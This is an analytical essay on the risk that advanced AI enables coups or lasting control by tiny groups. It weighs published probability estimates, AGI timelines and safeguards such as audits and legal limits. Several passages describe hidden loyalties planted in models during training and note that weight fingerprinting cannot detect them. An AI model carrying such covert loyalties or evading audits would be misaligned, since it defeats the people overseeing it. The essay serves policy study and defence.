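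Having many independent countries with different systems matters for all three losses, because it gives people other societies to compare with their own and somewhere else to go. A merger of states, or a treaty that bound every major power to the same AI-enforced rules, would remove this variety, which Caplan considered the most important cause of change, even if it were excellent policy in other respects. The variety would also be harder to restore than a court or a newspaper.

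## How likely such losses are and how soon they could come

Several writers have estimated the chance that AI will cause a lasting loss. They were answering different questions, so their estimates are less comparable than they look, and nearly all of the estimates rest on personal judgement.

### Four questions in one number

AI will cause a lasting loss only if four things happen. It has to become capable enough. Someone has to use it to take power, or many separate decisions have to drift towards a similar result. The result has to be bad, and it has to last. The overall probability is:

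chance of a lasting loss = C × U × B × L

Here C is the chance that the capability arrives, U the chance that it then leads to misuse or drift, B the chance that the result is bad, and L the chance that a bad result lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are 80%, 25%, 70% and 40%. Someone with these beliefs could truthfully report an 80% chance of dangerously capable AI, a 20% chance that it arrives and leads to a takeover or drift, a 14% chance of a bad outcome, or about a 6% chance (the product of all four) of a bad outcome that lasts.

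Each step also needs its own evidence. An AI that designs better computer chips, for example, is evidence about C but offers little evidence about whether an army would let AI command its soldiers. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that support for one step in a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path, and they decline to give a numerical probability of extinction.

The best-known estimate, "p(doom)", usually means the chance that AI causes human extinction, so it leaves out futures in which people survive under a tyrant. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that such figures sound scientific although no data support them. Her example is a post by Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. She later misstates this as a chance of extinction by 2030, although a decade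 from September 2026 ends in 2036.

### A 23% chance of control by a tiny group

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, estimates a probability of about 23% that control of humanity's future will fall to a group of fewer than 25. The estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on people solving the alignment problem.

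Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%. This figure is lower, according to nonplus, mainly because governments can notice a company's growing power and step in before it goes too far.

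These routes face different obstacles. An autocrat already controls a state but would have to beat the countries that now lead in AI. A democratic leader who works with a company starts with the best AI, and the government, which would otherwise be the company's main obstacle, is helping it. The pair would still have to overcome courts, legislators, rival companies and their own staff. If nonplus is roughly right about the proportions, relying on governments to restrain AI companies would address only about a third of the risk and could make some of the rest worse.

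The 8% also depends on the government noticing in time. In the kind of acceleration that worries Cotra, officials who expected to have years to respond might have only weeks.

To reach these figures, nonplus combined direct gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can be very sensitive to its inputs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a route has four steps, and each has a 60% chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded. The route then has a 13% chance overall. At 50% per step, the overall chance is 6%, and at 70% it is 24%. Few people could say with confidence whether a step deserves 50% or 70%, but the overall chance differs by a factor of four.

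A model like this is still useful because forecasters who use it have to say which step they doubt, and they can discover that their overall guess contradicts their views about the parts. But if the two agree, that is weak confirmation, because the same person supplied both. This is why nonplus gives wide ranges.

### From a conditional estimate to an overall one

The 23% applies only if both of its conditions hold. If there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives this century and people solve alignment, the scenario contributes:

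0.50 × 0.23 = 0.115, or about 11.5%

With a 25% chance of meeting the conditions, the contribution would be about 6%, and with an 80% chance it would be about 18%. These figures leave out the possibility that a tiny group might take control with weaker AI or AI that is only partly aligned. If the chance of that were 4% in the half of cases where the conditions fail, it would add another 2 points, for a total of 13.5%.

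Progress on alignment would raise the risk of people using AI to take over, while lowering the risk of AI taking over for itself. If superintelligence were certain to arrive, the first risk would rise from 11.5% to about 21% as the chance of solving alignment rose from 50% to 90%. The total risk might still be much smaller, but people would account for a larger share of it.

The estimate also leaves out many of the losses discussed here. It excludes a world in which a million families own all the machines, and one in which everyone has slowly lost influence to AI systems that nobody controls. The outcome given a 23% chance also might not be bad, since twenty-five people could share their power or give it back. Tom Davidson, the lead author of Forethought's work on coups, thinks that even ten rulers would be better than one, because they would represent more moral views and have to compromise,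 but he still considers ten very bad.

### Davidson's estimate for the United States

In an interview with Gus Docker first published in July 2025, Davidson guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States in the next 30 years was "10% or something". He would have said about 2% if he had ignored AI and considered only existing political trends. The interview appeared as the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, and the figures here come from the transcript in Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

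He based the higher number partly on an expectation that AI would keep improving quickly, and partly on US politics. He saw no interest in regulating AI companies, and a president who was successfully using legal strategies to expand his power. The people most able to attempt a coup therefore faced the weakest restraints. A reader who expects Congress or the courts to recover would have reason to expect a lower number.

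A 10% chance spread evenly over 30 years would be about 0.35% a year, or 1.7% over the first five years. But Davidson thinks the risk will probably appear and be settled within about four years. Countries could then become much safer than they are now if they had built AI systems that protect the balance of power. When Docker asked about the next five years, Davidson said there was a risk but gave no number.

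### MacAskill's estimate for the whole future

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than extinction or AI taking power from humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If it falls, people at the end of the century will be much better able than people today to predict how good the long-run future will be.

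A simple case makes the claim easier to grasp. Suppose the future will turn out either excellent, with a value of 1, or worthless, with a value of 0, and each is equally likely. The variance is then:

p × (1 − p) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

where p is the chance of the excellent future. Suppose some event this century, such as the founding of a world government, will certainly happen and is equally likely to go well or badly. If it goes well, p rises to 79%, and if it goes badly, p falls to 21%. Either way, the variance drops to about 0.17, which is a third lower.

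The expected variance would also fall by a third if this century had a one in three chance of settling the future completely and a two in three chance of settling nothing. MacAskill's figure fits both cases, so it is not the probability of lock-in. It is not the probability of a loss either, because uncertainty falls just as much when things go well. He says he is not confident the events he has in mind will happen, only that they are likely enough to make work on them valuable.

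### Why the numbers cannot be added or ranked

| Source | Figure | What it measures | Place and period | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus | About 23% | Fewer than 25 people controlling the future | World, no date given | Superintelligence this century and solved alignment |
| Davidson, in Cognitive Revolution | About 10% | An AI-enabled coup | United States, 30 years from 2025 | Fast progress in AI and weak restraints |
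| MacAskill, for Forethought | About a third | Expected fall in the variance of the future's value | World, this century | AGI reasonably likely within people's lifetimes |

Adding the converted figure of 11.5% for world control to Davidson's 10% for an American coup would count some futures twice. When Forethought introduced its report on coups, it suggested that the best strategy for someone who wanted to rule the world might be to seize the United States first, or whichever country led in AI. If there is a 4% chance that an American coup happens and leads to world control, the chance of at least one of the two is 17.5%, not 21.5%.

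Ranking them would be just as misleading, because a coup that collapsed after three years would fully count towards Davidson's estimate but might hardly affect MacAskill's. The three estimates are also not independent. Davidson and MacAskill both write for Forethought, and its newsletter published the 23% estimate, so the agreement among the three may reflect shared assumptions about how far and how fast AI will advance.

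### What experts and forecasters can add

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). More than half thought that authoritarian control and worsening inequality each deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The worry therefore extends well beyond a few specialists, but people can be very concerned about something they consider unlikely.

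The same survey shows how much wording matters. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer. Questions about politics after AGI are harder than either of these, and opinions about them are probably at least as sensitive to wording.

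Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

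These results are about C, the arrival of the capability. Superforecasters may still be better than AI executives at judging whether a president would ignore a court. A forecast might therefore use the executives' dates for AI and the superforecasters' political judgments, although nobody has a track record of predicting how the two interact.

### When AGI might arrive

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years, sooner than he previously forecast, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. By AGI, he means human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) traces the forecast to an interview in *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* and adds that DeepMind still has several technical limitations to overcome.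 Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein test" of whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

His co-founder Shane Legg expects a weaker form sooner. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that on 25 November he put the chance of "minimal AGI" by then at more than half, with 65% as a provisional estimate. Legg uses the term for AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can, which does not include rediscovering general relativity. The two forecasts are therefore compatible, since an AI could meet Legg's standard in 2027 and still fail Hassabis's for years.

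Both men have an interest in the subject, which is a reason for caution about their forecasts. DeepMind launched an institute in September to study what comes after AGI, including safety and how to give everyone a stake in the resulting growth. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the company considers AGI close. Still, Todd's comparison suggests that dismissing such forecasts entirely would have been a worse mistake than believing them. Applying his adjustment to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would give a range from late 2028 to late 2035. This is only a rough guide, since Todd tested the adjustment on much shorter forecasts.

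Progress may also be speeding up. Dario Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI (quoted in rahulxyz, 2026). He argued that companies should slow down. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, the post that quotes him, argues that people should ignore what AI companies say about risk because they have kept releasing stronger models. Even if the post is right about the companies' intentions, that isn't evidence against the claim that progress has accelerated.

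### From AGI to armies and ministries

To put machines in charge after AGI arrived, a government would have to buy them, test them, connect them to its records and weapons, and then dismiss or bypass the people who had done the work. Jake Steckler's example of an army that took 12 years to replace its fitness test suggests how slow this can be. If AGI arrived in 2029 and an army took 15 years to automate, the danger of a coup by robot soldiers would come around 2044. If AI cut the delay to three years, the danger would come around 2032. Davidson's 30-year period covers both dates, so his estimate does not depend on which is right.

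The losses also require different levels of AI. Davidson thinks that planting hidden loyalties throughout a country's AI systems would more or less require AI that does most AI research, while a fully automated coup would require machines that can match human soldiers on the ground. A coup with more limited drones is conceivable, but the army might retake control unless the plotters had the support of the president or some other source of legitimacy. Today's systems can already be used for surveillance and online censorship that worsen democratic backsliding. The least severe losses could therefore begin long before AGI, and the most complete ones some time after it.

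Autocrats have a particular reason to adopt AI quickly. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) describes the trade-off between loyalty and competence. Capable generals and officials are best placed to stage a coup, so dictators tend to appoint mediocre people, and their states handle crises badly as a result. Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier argue that AI could help by monitoring subordinates more closely and by replacing them. An AI system might detect a change in a local official's spending without relying on informants, who have interests of their own.

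A dictator who wants to automate repression may not get a system that works. Many people see AI as a way to make repression cheaper, faster and more precise, but Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that the technology has inherent weaknesses. Dictators would also have to rely on some of the officials they suspect to install the system and supply its data. The regimes most eager to automate could therefore face the longest delays, at least until AI can do that work too.

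### Sudden and slow paths

On the fastest path Davidson described in July 2025, AI automates AI research within three years, by 2028, and a year later a few people control superintelligent AI. They might give it secret loyalties, or the government might deploy it with open loyalty to the president. In 2030, they seize power through robot soldiers, political capture or rapid backsliding. Amodei's account of AI helping to build its successors fits the early part of this path, but partial help is still some way from full automation. Davidson said he would see no risk within five years if an explosion in AI research were not possible.

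Other losses would take decades. A fortune that grows slightly faster than the economy takes a generation or more to become much larger relative to it, and a culture that hands its moral education to AI might take as long to show the effects. Americans would vote in at least seven presidential elections in 30 years, but a sudden loss could run its full course between two of them. Politicians might still hold back for fear of the next election, as Davidson points out, but voters would have no chance to correct a mistake in time.

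Slow change gives people more time to react, but it can also prolong the danger. Suppose the transition to advanced AI carries a 1% risk of a successful coup each year. The total risk would be about 5% over a five-year transition and about 18% over a 20-year one. The longer transition would be safer only if people used the time to cut the yearly risk to below about 0.25%.

### The case for slow diffusion

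The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, however fast research advances. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use those products widely. The last stage can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Organisations are especially slow to adopt AI for tasks where mistakes are dangerous, which would include most of what armies, courts and hospitals do.

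If they are right, the paths that depend on automating a whole state or economy would leave plenty of time for warnings and corrections. Much of the evidence from 2026 supports them. AI improved faster than most forecasters expected, yet Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve still saw relatively little displacement of workers, and every drone in Ukraine still needed a pilot. Sceptics who thought AI would stall were therefore wrong, but its rapid progress does little to weaken this argument.

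The diffusion argument is weaker for paths that need little diffusion. A company could use AI inside its own data centres to do research and find security flaws without waiting for others to adopt it. Some uses also spread quickly because they require no reorganisation. About a fifth of American adults, for example, used AI or planned to use it for information about the 2026 midterms. The strongest form of the argument applies to careful institutions, but the people most likely to abuse AI may not be careful. A government that mainly wants to frighten its opponents can deploy a system that makes too many errors to be used in a hospital.

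### Doubts about long-run predictions

Even if someone seizes power, the effects centuries later are hard to predict. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The Scope of Longtermism* that for most decisions, the chance of a large effect on the far future falls quickly with time, or the chances of good and bad effects roughly cancel. Researchers have found few clear examples of events with measurable effects centuries later. Thorstad allows for exceptions such as tracking dangerous asteroids, but scientists can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, and nobody can do anything similar for dictators with superintelligence.

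MacAskill answers that past change is a poor guide if its causes are about to disappear. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles in one slot. The comparison shows that a settled future could follow a chaotic past, but not that history is settling now, and AI seems for now to be speeding up change. His case therefore depends on the specific technologies he describes, such as institutions run by AGI and greatly extended lifespans, none of which exists yet.

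Thorstad's doubts weaken claims about the very long run most. Suppose a tiny group has an 11.5% chance of gaining control. If its rule has a 1% chance of lasting a million years, the chance of a million-year regime is about 0.1%. If its rule has a 50% chance of lasting 50 years, the chance of a regime that outlasts most of today's adults is almost 6%. Someone who rejects every prediction about the distant future would still have good reason to worry about the 50-year regime.

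### Which past cases to count

Forecasters of lasting losses have no reference class, meaning a group of similar cases from which to estimate the risk. An insurer has one for house fires, because it can count fires in similar houses. Forecasters could count coups, but the United States has never had a successful one, and most coups elsewhere happened in much poorer countries. They could count technological revolutions, but there have been only a few, and none produced machines that could replace soldiers and officials. No group of fewer than 25 people has ever controlled the whole world, which could mean that such control is nearly impossible, or only that nobody has yet had the means.

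This is the best reason to distrust any precise figure, including a very low one. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million also has to choose which past cases are relevant, and has no more data than nonplus or Davidson. The estimates are more useful for showing which assumptions matter. If a forecaster's figure would double after a particular event, others can watch for that event even if they reject the figure.

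Davidson tentatively suggested watching the gaps in capability among the leading AI companies and between them and openly available models, how much of the government and army runs on AI, and whether that AI would refuse illegal orders. He would also check whether Congress and the courts can see how companies and the executive branch use AI that can design weapons. People could measure most of these every year, unlike the probability of a coup.

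## What could keep the future open, and at what cost

People could change the conditions that Tom Davidson lists as warning signs, such as government AI that would obey an illegal order. Whether a change would help depends on which mechanism it interrupts, whether anyone can make it in time, and how easily a determined leader could undo it. The table compares the main proposals on these points. It gives each deadline as a stage in the spread of AI because nobody can predict the dates reliably.

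| Safeguard | What it interrupts | Who must act | Deadline | How a leader could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Coups by loyal machines | Developers, armies, legislatures | Before machines replace soldiers | Retrain the AI or change the law |
| Independent audits | Hidden loyalties | Developers, regulators | Before AI does most AI research | Deny access or pick friendly auditors |
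| Several suppliers | Hidden loyalties, hacking | Armies, ministries | Before the state depends on one system | Merge the projects or blacklist a supplier |
| Access for legislatures and courts | Exclusive access to the best AI | Developers, legislatures | Before one project gains a long lead | Classify the systems as secret |
| Wider ownership, taxes on capital | Lasting inequality | Legislatures | While workers still have bargaining power | Repeal the tax or take over the fund |
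| Right to a human decision | Automated repression, loss of influence | Legislatures, courts | Before ministries lose experienced staff | Keep the officials but give them no time |
| Varied sources of information | Controlled or narrow debate | Developers, regulators, readers | Before most people rely on one assistant | Allow only approved models |
| Expiry clauses | Permanent treaties and institutions | Governments | When they sign | Control the renewal vote |

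### Rules against seizing power

A rule against misusing AI could be a law, a term in a contract or a company policy. Forethought points out that laws are hard to pass but also hard to repeal, while a company can easily adopt or drop a policy.

The most direct rule is for AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. But a single request may not reveal a plot. Much of the early work resembles ordinary lobbying, and attackers look for security flaws the same way as people who want to fix them. Forethought therefore suggests that developers record how people use their systems and look for suspicious patterns across many sessions. Those records would need protection, since a government could use them to find its critics.

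Forethought proposes dividing command of military AI systems. Orders could pass through several officials, or require approval from several senior officers, possibly with a judge able to veto them. These checks take time, which an army under missile attack does not have, so they would probably need an exception for urgent defence. People plotting a coup would try to disguise it as urgent defence to use that exception.

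Auditors looking for hidden loyalties would need access to a model's internal workings, its training data, the training code and that code's change history. Developers can also make tampering harder by having different teams control different stages of training. After training, they can compute a digital fingerprint from the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and store copies in several places. If anyone later alters the weights, the model's fingerprint will no longer match the stored copies, but this check cannot detect a loyalty that someone planted during training. Forethought wants these measures to work even against senior executives, but executives usually have to approve and pay for them.

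Governments have come closer to adopting multiple suppliers than any other safeguard, though perhaps for other reasons. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists agreements from May with eight AI companies to put their systems on the military's classified networks. Having several suppliers helps only if their systems can check one another, and it also makes it easier for the government to replace a company that insists on limits. Adam Conner describes such a dispute in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government acted against Anthropic for trying to negotiate its contract for classified work, and OpenAI signed its own contract a day later. The administration has since fought in court to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

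Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards. It replies that no one can remove certain safeguards alone, such as contract terms built into the technology, and that others would be harder to remove if they worked well and imposed little burden. It adds that leaders might never consider a coup if they saw no clear opportunity. The Anthropic dispute weakens the first reply, because a government that cannot change a contract may still be able to punish the company that insists on it. The last reply seems stronger, and it also favours acting early, while leaders don't yet know who will control the best AI and so have reason to restrain whoever does.

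### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic has written the most explicit company rule against helping with illegitimate power grabs. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its AI. One of its seven "hard constraints" forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control, and no user or argument is supposed to override it. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs have always needed, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic.

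In less extreme cases, Claude has to judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate. It should consider whether the person is using fair means such as winning an election, whether courts, voters and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic adds that laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, or may change to allow them, so Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law. A rule that only tells AI to obey the law would not guard against an elected leader who rewrites the law with the help of a loyal legislature.

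The hard constraint applies only to flagrant cases, and it forbids Claude from taking part in a coup but doesn't require Claude to stop one. It is also a company policy, and Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as an alignment tool, not a source of legal liability. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi argues that it is too early to make the constitution difficult to amend, because it will contain mistakes. That is sensible, but it leaves Anthropic free to rewrite a rule that is partly meant to restrain Anthropic.

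OpenAI relies less on its models' judgement about society. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, includes "red-line principles" based on human safety and human rights. They rule out using the models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that if it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. It also promises never to use hidden instructions in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

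Letting AI judge legitimacy gives the company that trains its judgement influence over politics, but a plot may succeed under narrower rules if it breaks none of them. Neither document shows how a model would behave in a real constitutional crisis, so Forethought wants independent groups to test models in many imagined crises and developers to publish how well their models follow the rules.

### Protection against slower losses

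Wider ownership of capital would interrupt automation's shift of income to a few families. If a public fund acquired 2% of all remaining private capital each year, it would own about a third after 20 years. In the earlier example with a labour share of 20%, the richest tenth received 58% of all income. If the fund then paid everyone an equal dividend, the richest tenth's share would fall to 42%.

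Existing owners would bear the cost, and might invest less or move their money abroad. The fund's managers would also have great power over companies, so a government that wanted to reward its friends would try to control the fund. Giving each citizen a personal holding would avoid that, but people who need money may sell. Many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply in the 1990s.

Shifting some taxes from payrolls to capital could also slow the replacement of workers, because it would reduce the tax advantage that software has over employees. It would keep revenue coming in if wages shrank. Legislatures could pass this shift more easily while most voters still earned wages and could strike.

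A right to a human decision is meant to keep someone responsible for what automated government does. EU data protection law already gives people a qualified right not to face important decisions made solely by a machine. But an official who has to review 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will mostly agree with them. Spending 15 minutes on each case would require more than 12 times as many officials. A legislature could limit the cost by reserving full reviews for decisions such as detention, loss of benefits or removal from the electoral register. It could also require ministries to publish how often officials reject the machine's recommendations.

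To protect open inquiry, people need sources of information that don't share an owner or a training process. Governments could fund independent journalism and avoid licensing rules that only one or two companies could meet, though more sources would mean more unreliable ones. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) suggests giving people who already live under autocracies communication tools that still work under AI surveillance and censorship, but criminals would use these tools too.

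### What the law covers in late 2026

Legislators wrote most of the new AI laws with other harms in mind. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk mainly by whether a single incident would kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in losses, so a bloodless seizure of power might not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach. Both laws could help indirectly, because published frameworks and incident reports show outsiders some of what developers are doing, and SB 53 also protects whistleblowers.

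The EU AI Act does more to address democratic backsliding. It bans social scoring and some forms of manipulation, limits live facial recognition by police, and places stricter requirements on AI meant to influence elections. But it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, including those most useful in a coup.

The Council of Europe's AI convention comes closest to naming the loss of democracy as a harm. It requires countries to try to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers and the independence of judges. The convention does not cover national defence, allows exceptions for national security, and binds only countries that ratify it. A treaty would also be unlikely to stop a government determined to weaken its courts.

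The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, has less legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". The companies promise four layers of checks on their work, including outside reviews and supervision by independent boards. Amodei signed for Anthropic but called the pact only "a start". The outside evaluators could look for hidden loyalties if their agreements allowed it. The reported terms restrain the companies but not a president who controls their AI.

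None of these laws and agreements addresses who owns the machines or how to divide the income from them.

### Government control over model releases

The United States has moved towards controlling which models companies can release. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models and expressly ruled out using it to create mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for approval to release it widely. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only.

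The government had a reason to intervene, because Mythos could find and exploit security flaws well enough to alarm officials. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department removed the controls on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns. If a government could never stop a dangerous release, companies alone would decide whether it went ahead.

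However, the rules are secret. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The framework shifts power from companies to the president without giving Congress or the courts a matching ability to check how he uses it. In the earlier article, Conner imagines the administration secretly making the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to new models before an election, and refusing the Democrats. A president could also delay a company that had offended him and approve its competitor. There is no evidence that either has happened.

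Legal commentators disagree about what is wrong with the order. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks it laid the groundwork for a workable system but was wrong not to make that system mandatory. A statute could address both objections. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, if the government discloses the decision, the company can challenge it in court, and Congress can override it. In September, a coalition asked Trump to release the framework in a letter published by ARI (2026). Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the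 framework.

### Delaying choices and setting expiry dates

MacAskill proposes postponing irreversible decisions. Countries could agree not to claim large resources in space yet, or agree now on limits that would apply only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Such an agreement may be easiest to reach while nobody expects to need it, because no country yet knows that the agreement would put it at a disadvantage.

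Countries could also try to slow the period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Each country fears that a rival would continue in secret, but MacAskill thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would prefer to avoid an upheaval that might remove them from power. Guaranteeing each country a share of the resulting economy might also help. He argues that a guaranteed 80% of an enormous economy is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. Delay would mean later medical discoveries and slower growth, and it would be worse than useless if only the more careful countries slowed down.

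For institutions that cannot be delayed, MacAskill recommends clauses that dissolve the institution unless people vote to renew it. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The interim agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

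An expiry clause can fail even if everyone obeys it. Imagine that 20 countries found a joint AGI project under a treaty that lapses after 20 years unless a majority renews it. By then, the project's AI runs their power grids, hospitals and air defences, and no member has staff who could do the work without it. Most governments dislike how the project's board has behaved, but ending the treaty would shut down their hospitals, so they renew it. Letting the treaty lapse could be worse if nobody had decided what should happen to the machines, because the board would keep them and lose only its legal duty to answer to the members.

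To avoid this, the founders would have to keep a working alternative throughout the 20 years, decide in advance who would receive the machines, and keep the renewal decision away from anyone who benefits from it. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one over Iran for more than four decades.

A fixed expiry date may also come too late. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation has been done. If computing power doubled every year, computation that would take 20 years at the starting rate would be finished in a little over four. That would bring the review forward during rapid change, but legislators might not be able to understand what had changed by then.

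### Central control or wide access

Strict central control makes it harder for terrorists to obtain dangerous AI, and a project with a long lead has time to pause for safety tests. But central control also gives whoever runs the project the advantage they would need to stage a coup. Wide access lets more people resist a power grab, but it also lets more people build a weapon.

Forethought's compromise is to share the most dangerous capabilities among a few bodies that watch one another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each body holding a capability independently has a 5% chance of trying to seize power with it and a 2% chance of letting it leak. If five bodies hold the capability instead of one, and a coup would need at least three of them, the risk of a coup falls from 5% to about 0.1%, but the risk of a leak rises from 2% to almost 10%. With 1,000 holders, a leak is practically certain.

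The calculation assumes that the five bodies decide independently. If a president could command three of them, the risk of a coup would return to about 5% while the risk of a leak stayed near 10%. Control that only looked shared would therefore be worse than either a single holder or real sharing. This is a reason to include opposition legislators and courts, and possibly other countries, among the bodies that decide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, so that no one government controls everything AI needs.

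Releasing a model by mistake is harder to reverse than restricting one by mistake. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. American law may also make such releases hard to prevent. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow way to regulate open-weight models, and *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that Trump's secret AI framework does not restrict open models after their release. Central control can also become irreversible if those who hold it use it to stay in power. The better choice therefore depends on the capability. Wide access suits AI that gives legal or political advice, since its main danger is that only one side has it. The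 case for tight control is strongest for AI that designs biological weapons, because even one extra user could be disastrous.

### Moral diversity among people with power

The number of people who share power also affects how well they use it. People who share power have to answer one another's objections, which a lone ruler may never hear. A larger group is more likely to include someone with a moral insight that the others lack. Its members can also bargain, each giving up what matters little to them for what matters more. But a larger group also finds it harder to agree, and is more likely to fight or to include someone who would do terrible damage.

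A simple model shows how these effects could balance:

chance of a good result = (1 − (1 − p)^N) × (1 − q)^N

Here N is the number of people with power, p is each person's chance of having a rare and important insight and acting on it, and q is each person's chance of ruining everything. If p is 1 in 10,000 and q is 1 in a million, the chance of a good result is 0.25% with 25 people, 94% with 50,000, and 37% with a million.

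The numbers are invented, and the fall at the end depends on assuming that one person could cause a catastrophe and nobody would stop them. That might be true if each person commanded an army of machines, but it is not true of voters. The model also treats the powerful as a random sample of humanity. Twenty-five members of one party's leadership would probably differ from each other much less than 25 strangers would, so the model may make small groups look better than they are. It supports preventing rule by a tiny clique far more clearly than it supports any upper limit on how many people share power. People also have a claim to a say in how they are governed, whether or not their participation improves the result.

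### Protecting rights for ever

Someone who wanted to guarantee free elections permanently could put AI in charge of enforcing them. The AI would need stable goals, protection against tampering and enough force to defeat any challenger. A tyrant would want the same three things, and could get them by taking over the system or by writing its original instructions.

The argument for building a permanent safeguard despite its drawbacks is that weaker protection may not last once machines have replaced the officials and soldiers who now uphold constitutions. If every safeguard expires or can be repealed, opponents of democracy can keep trying and need to succeed only once. People who would never accept slavery again may also see little value in leaving its ban open to repeal.

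The case against it is that people have often been confidently wrong about rights. A democracy that made its voting rules permanent in 1850 would have excluded women forever. Today's rules may contain equally serious errors, perhaps about AI systems that turn out to have interests of their own. MacAskill gives AI rights as an example of a decision that people are not yet wise enough to make permanently.

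Some constitutions try to protect the ability to change without making everything else permanent. Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that would abolish human dignity or the principles of democracy, but it lets the German people replace the whole document with a constitution they freely adopt. An AI enforcer could have similar instructions, and it would then have to decide whether the people had chosen freely. German judges who got this wrong would still depend on other people to obey them, whereas nobody could overrule the AI if it did.

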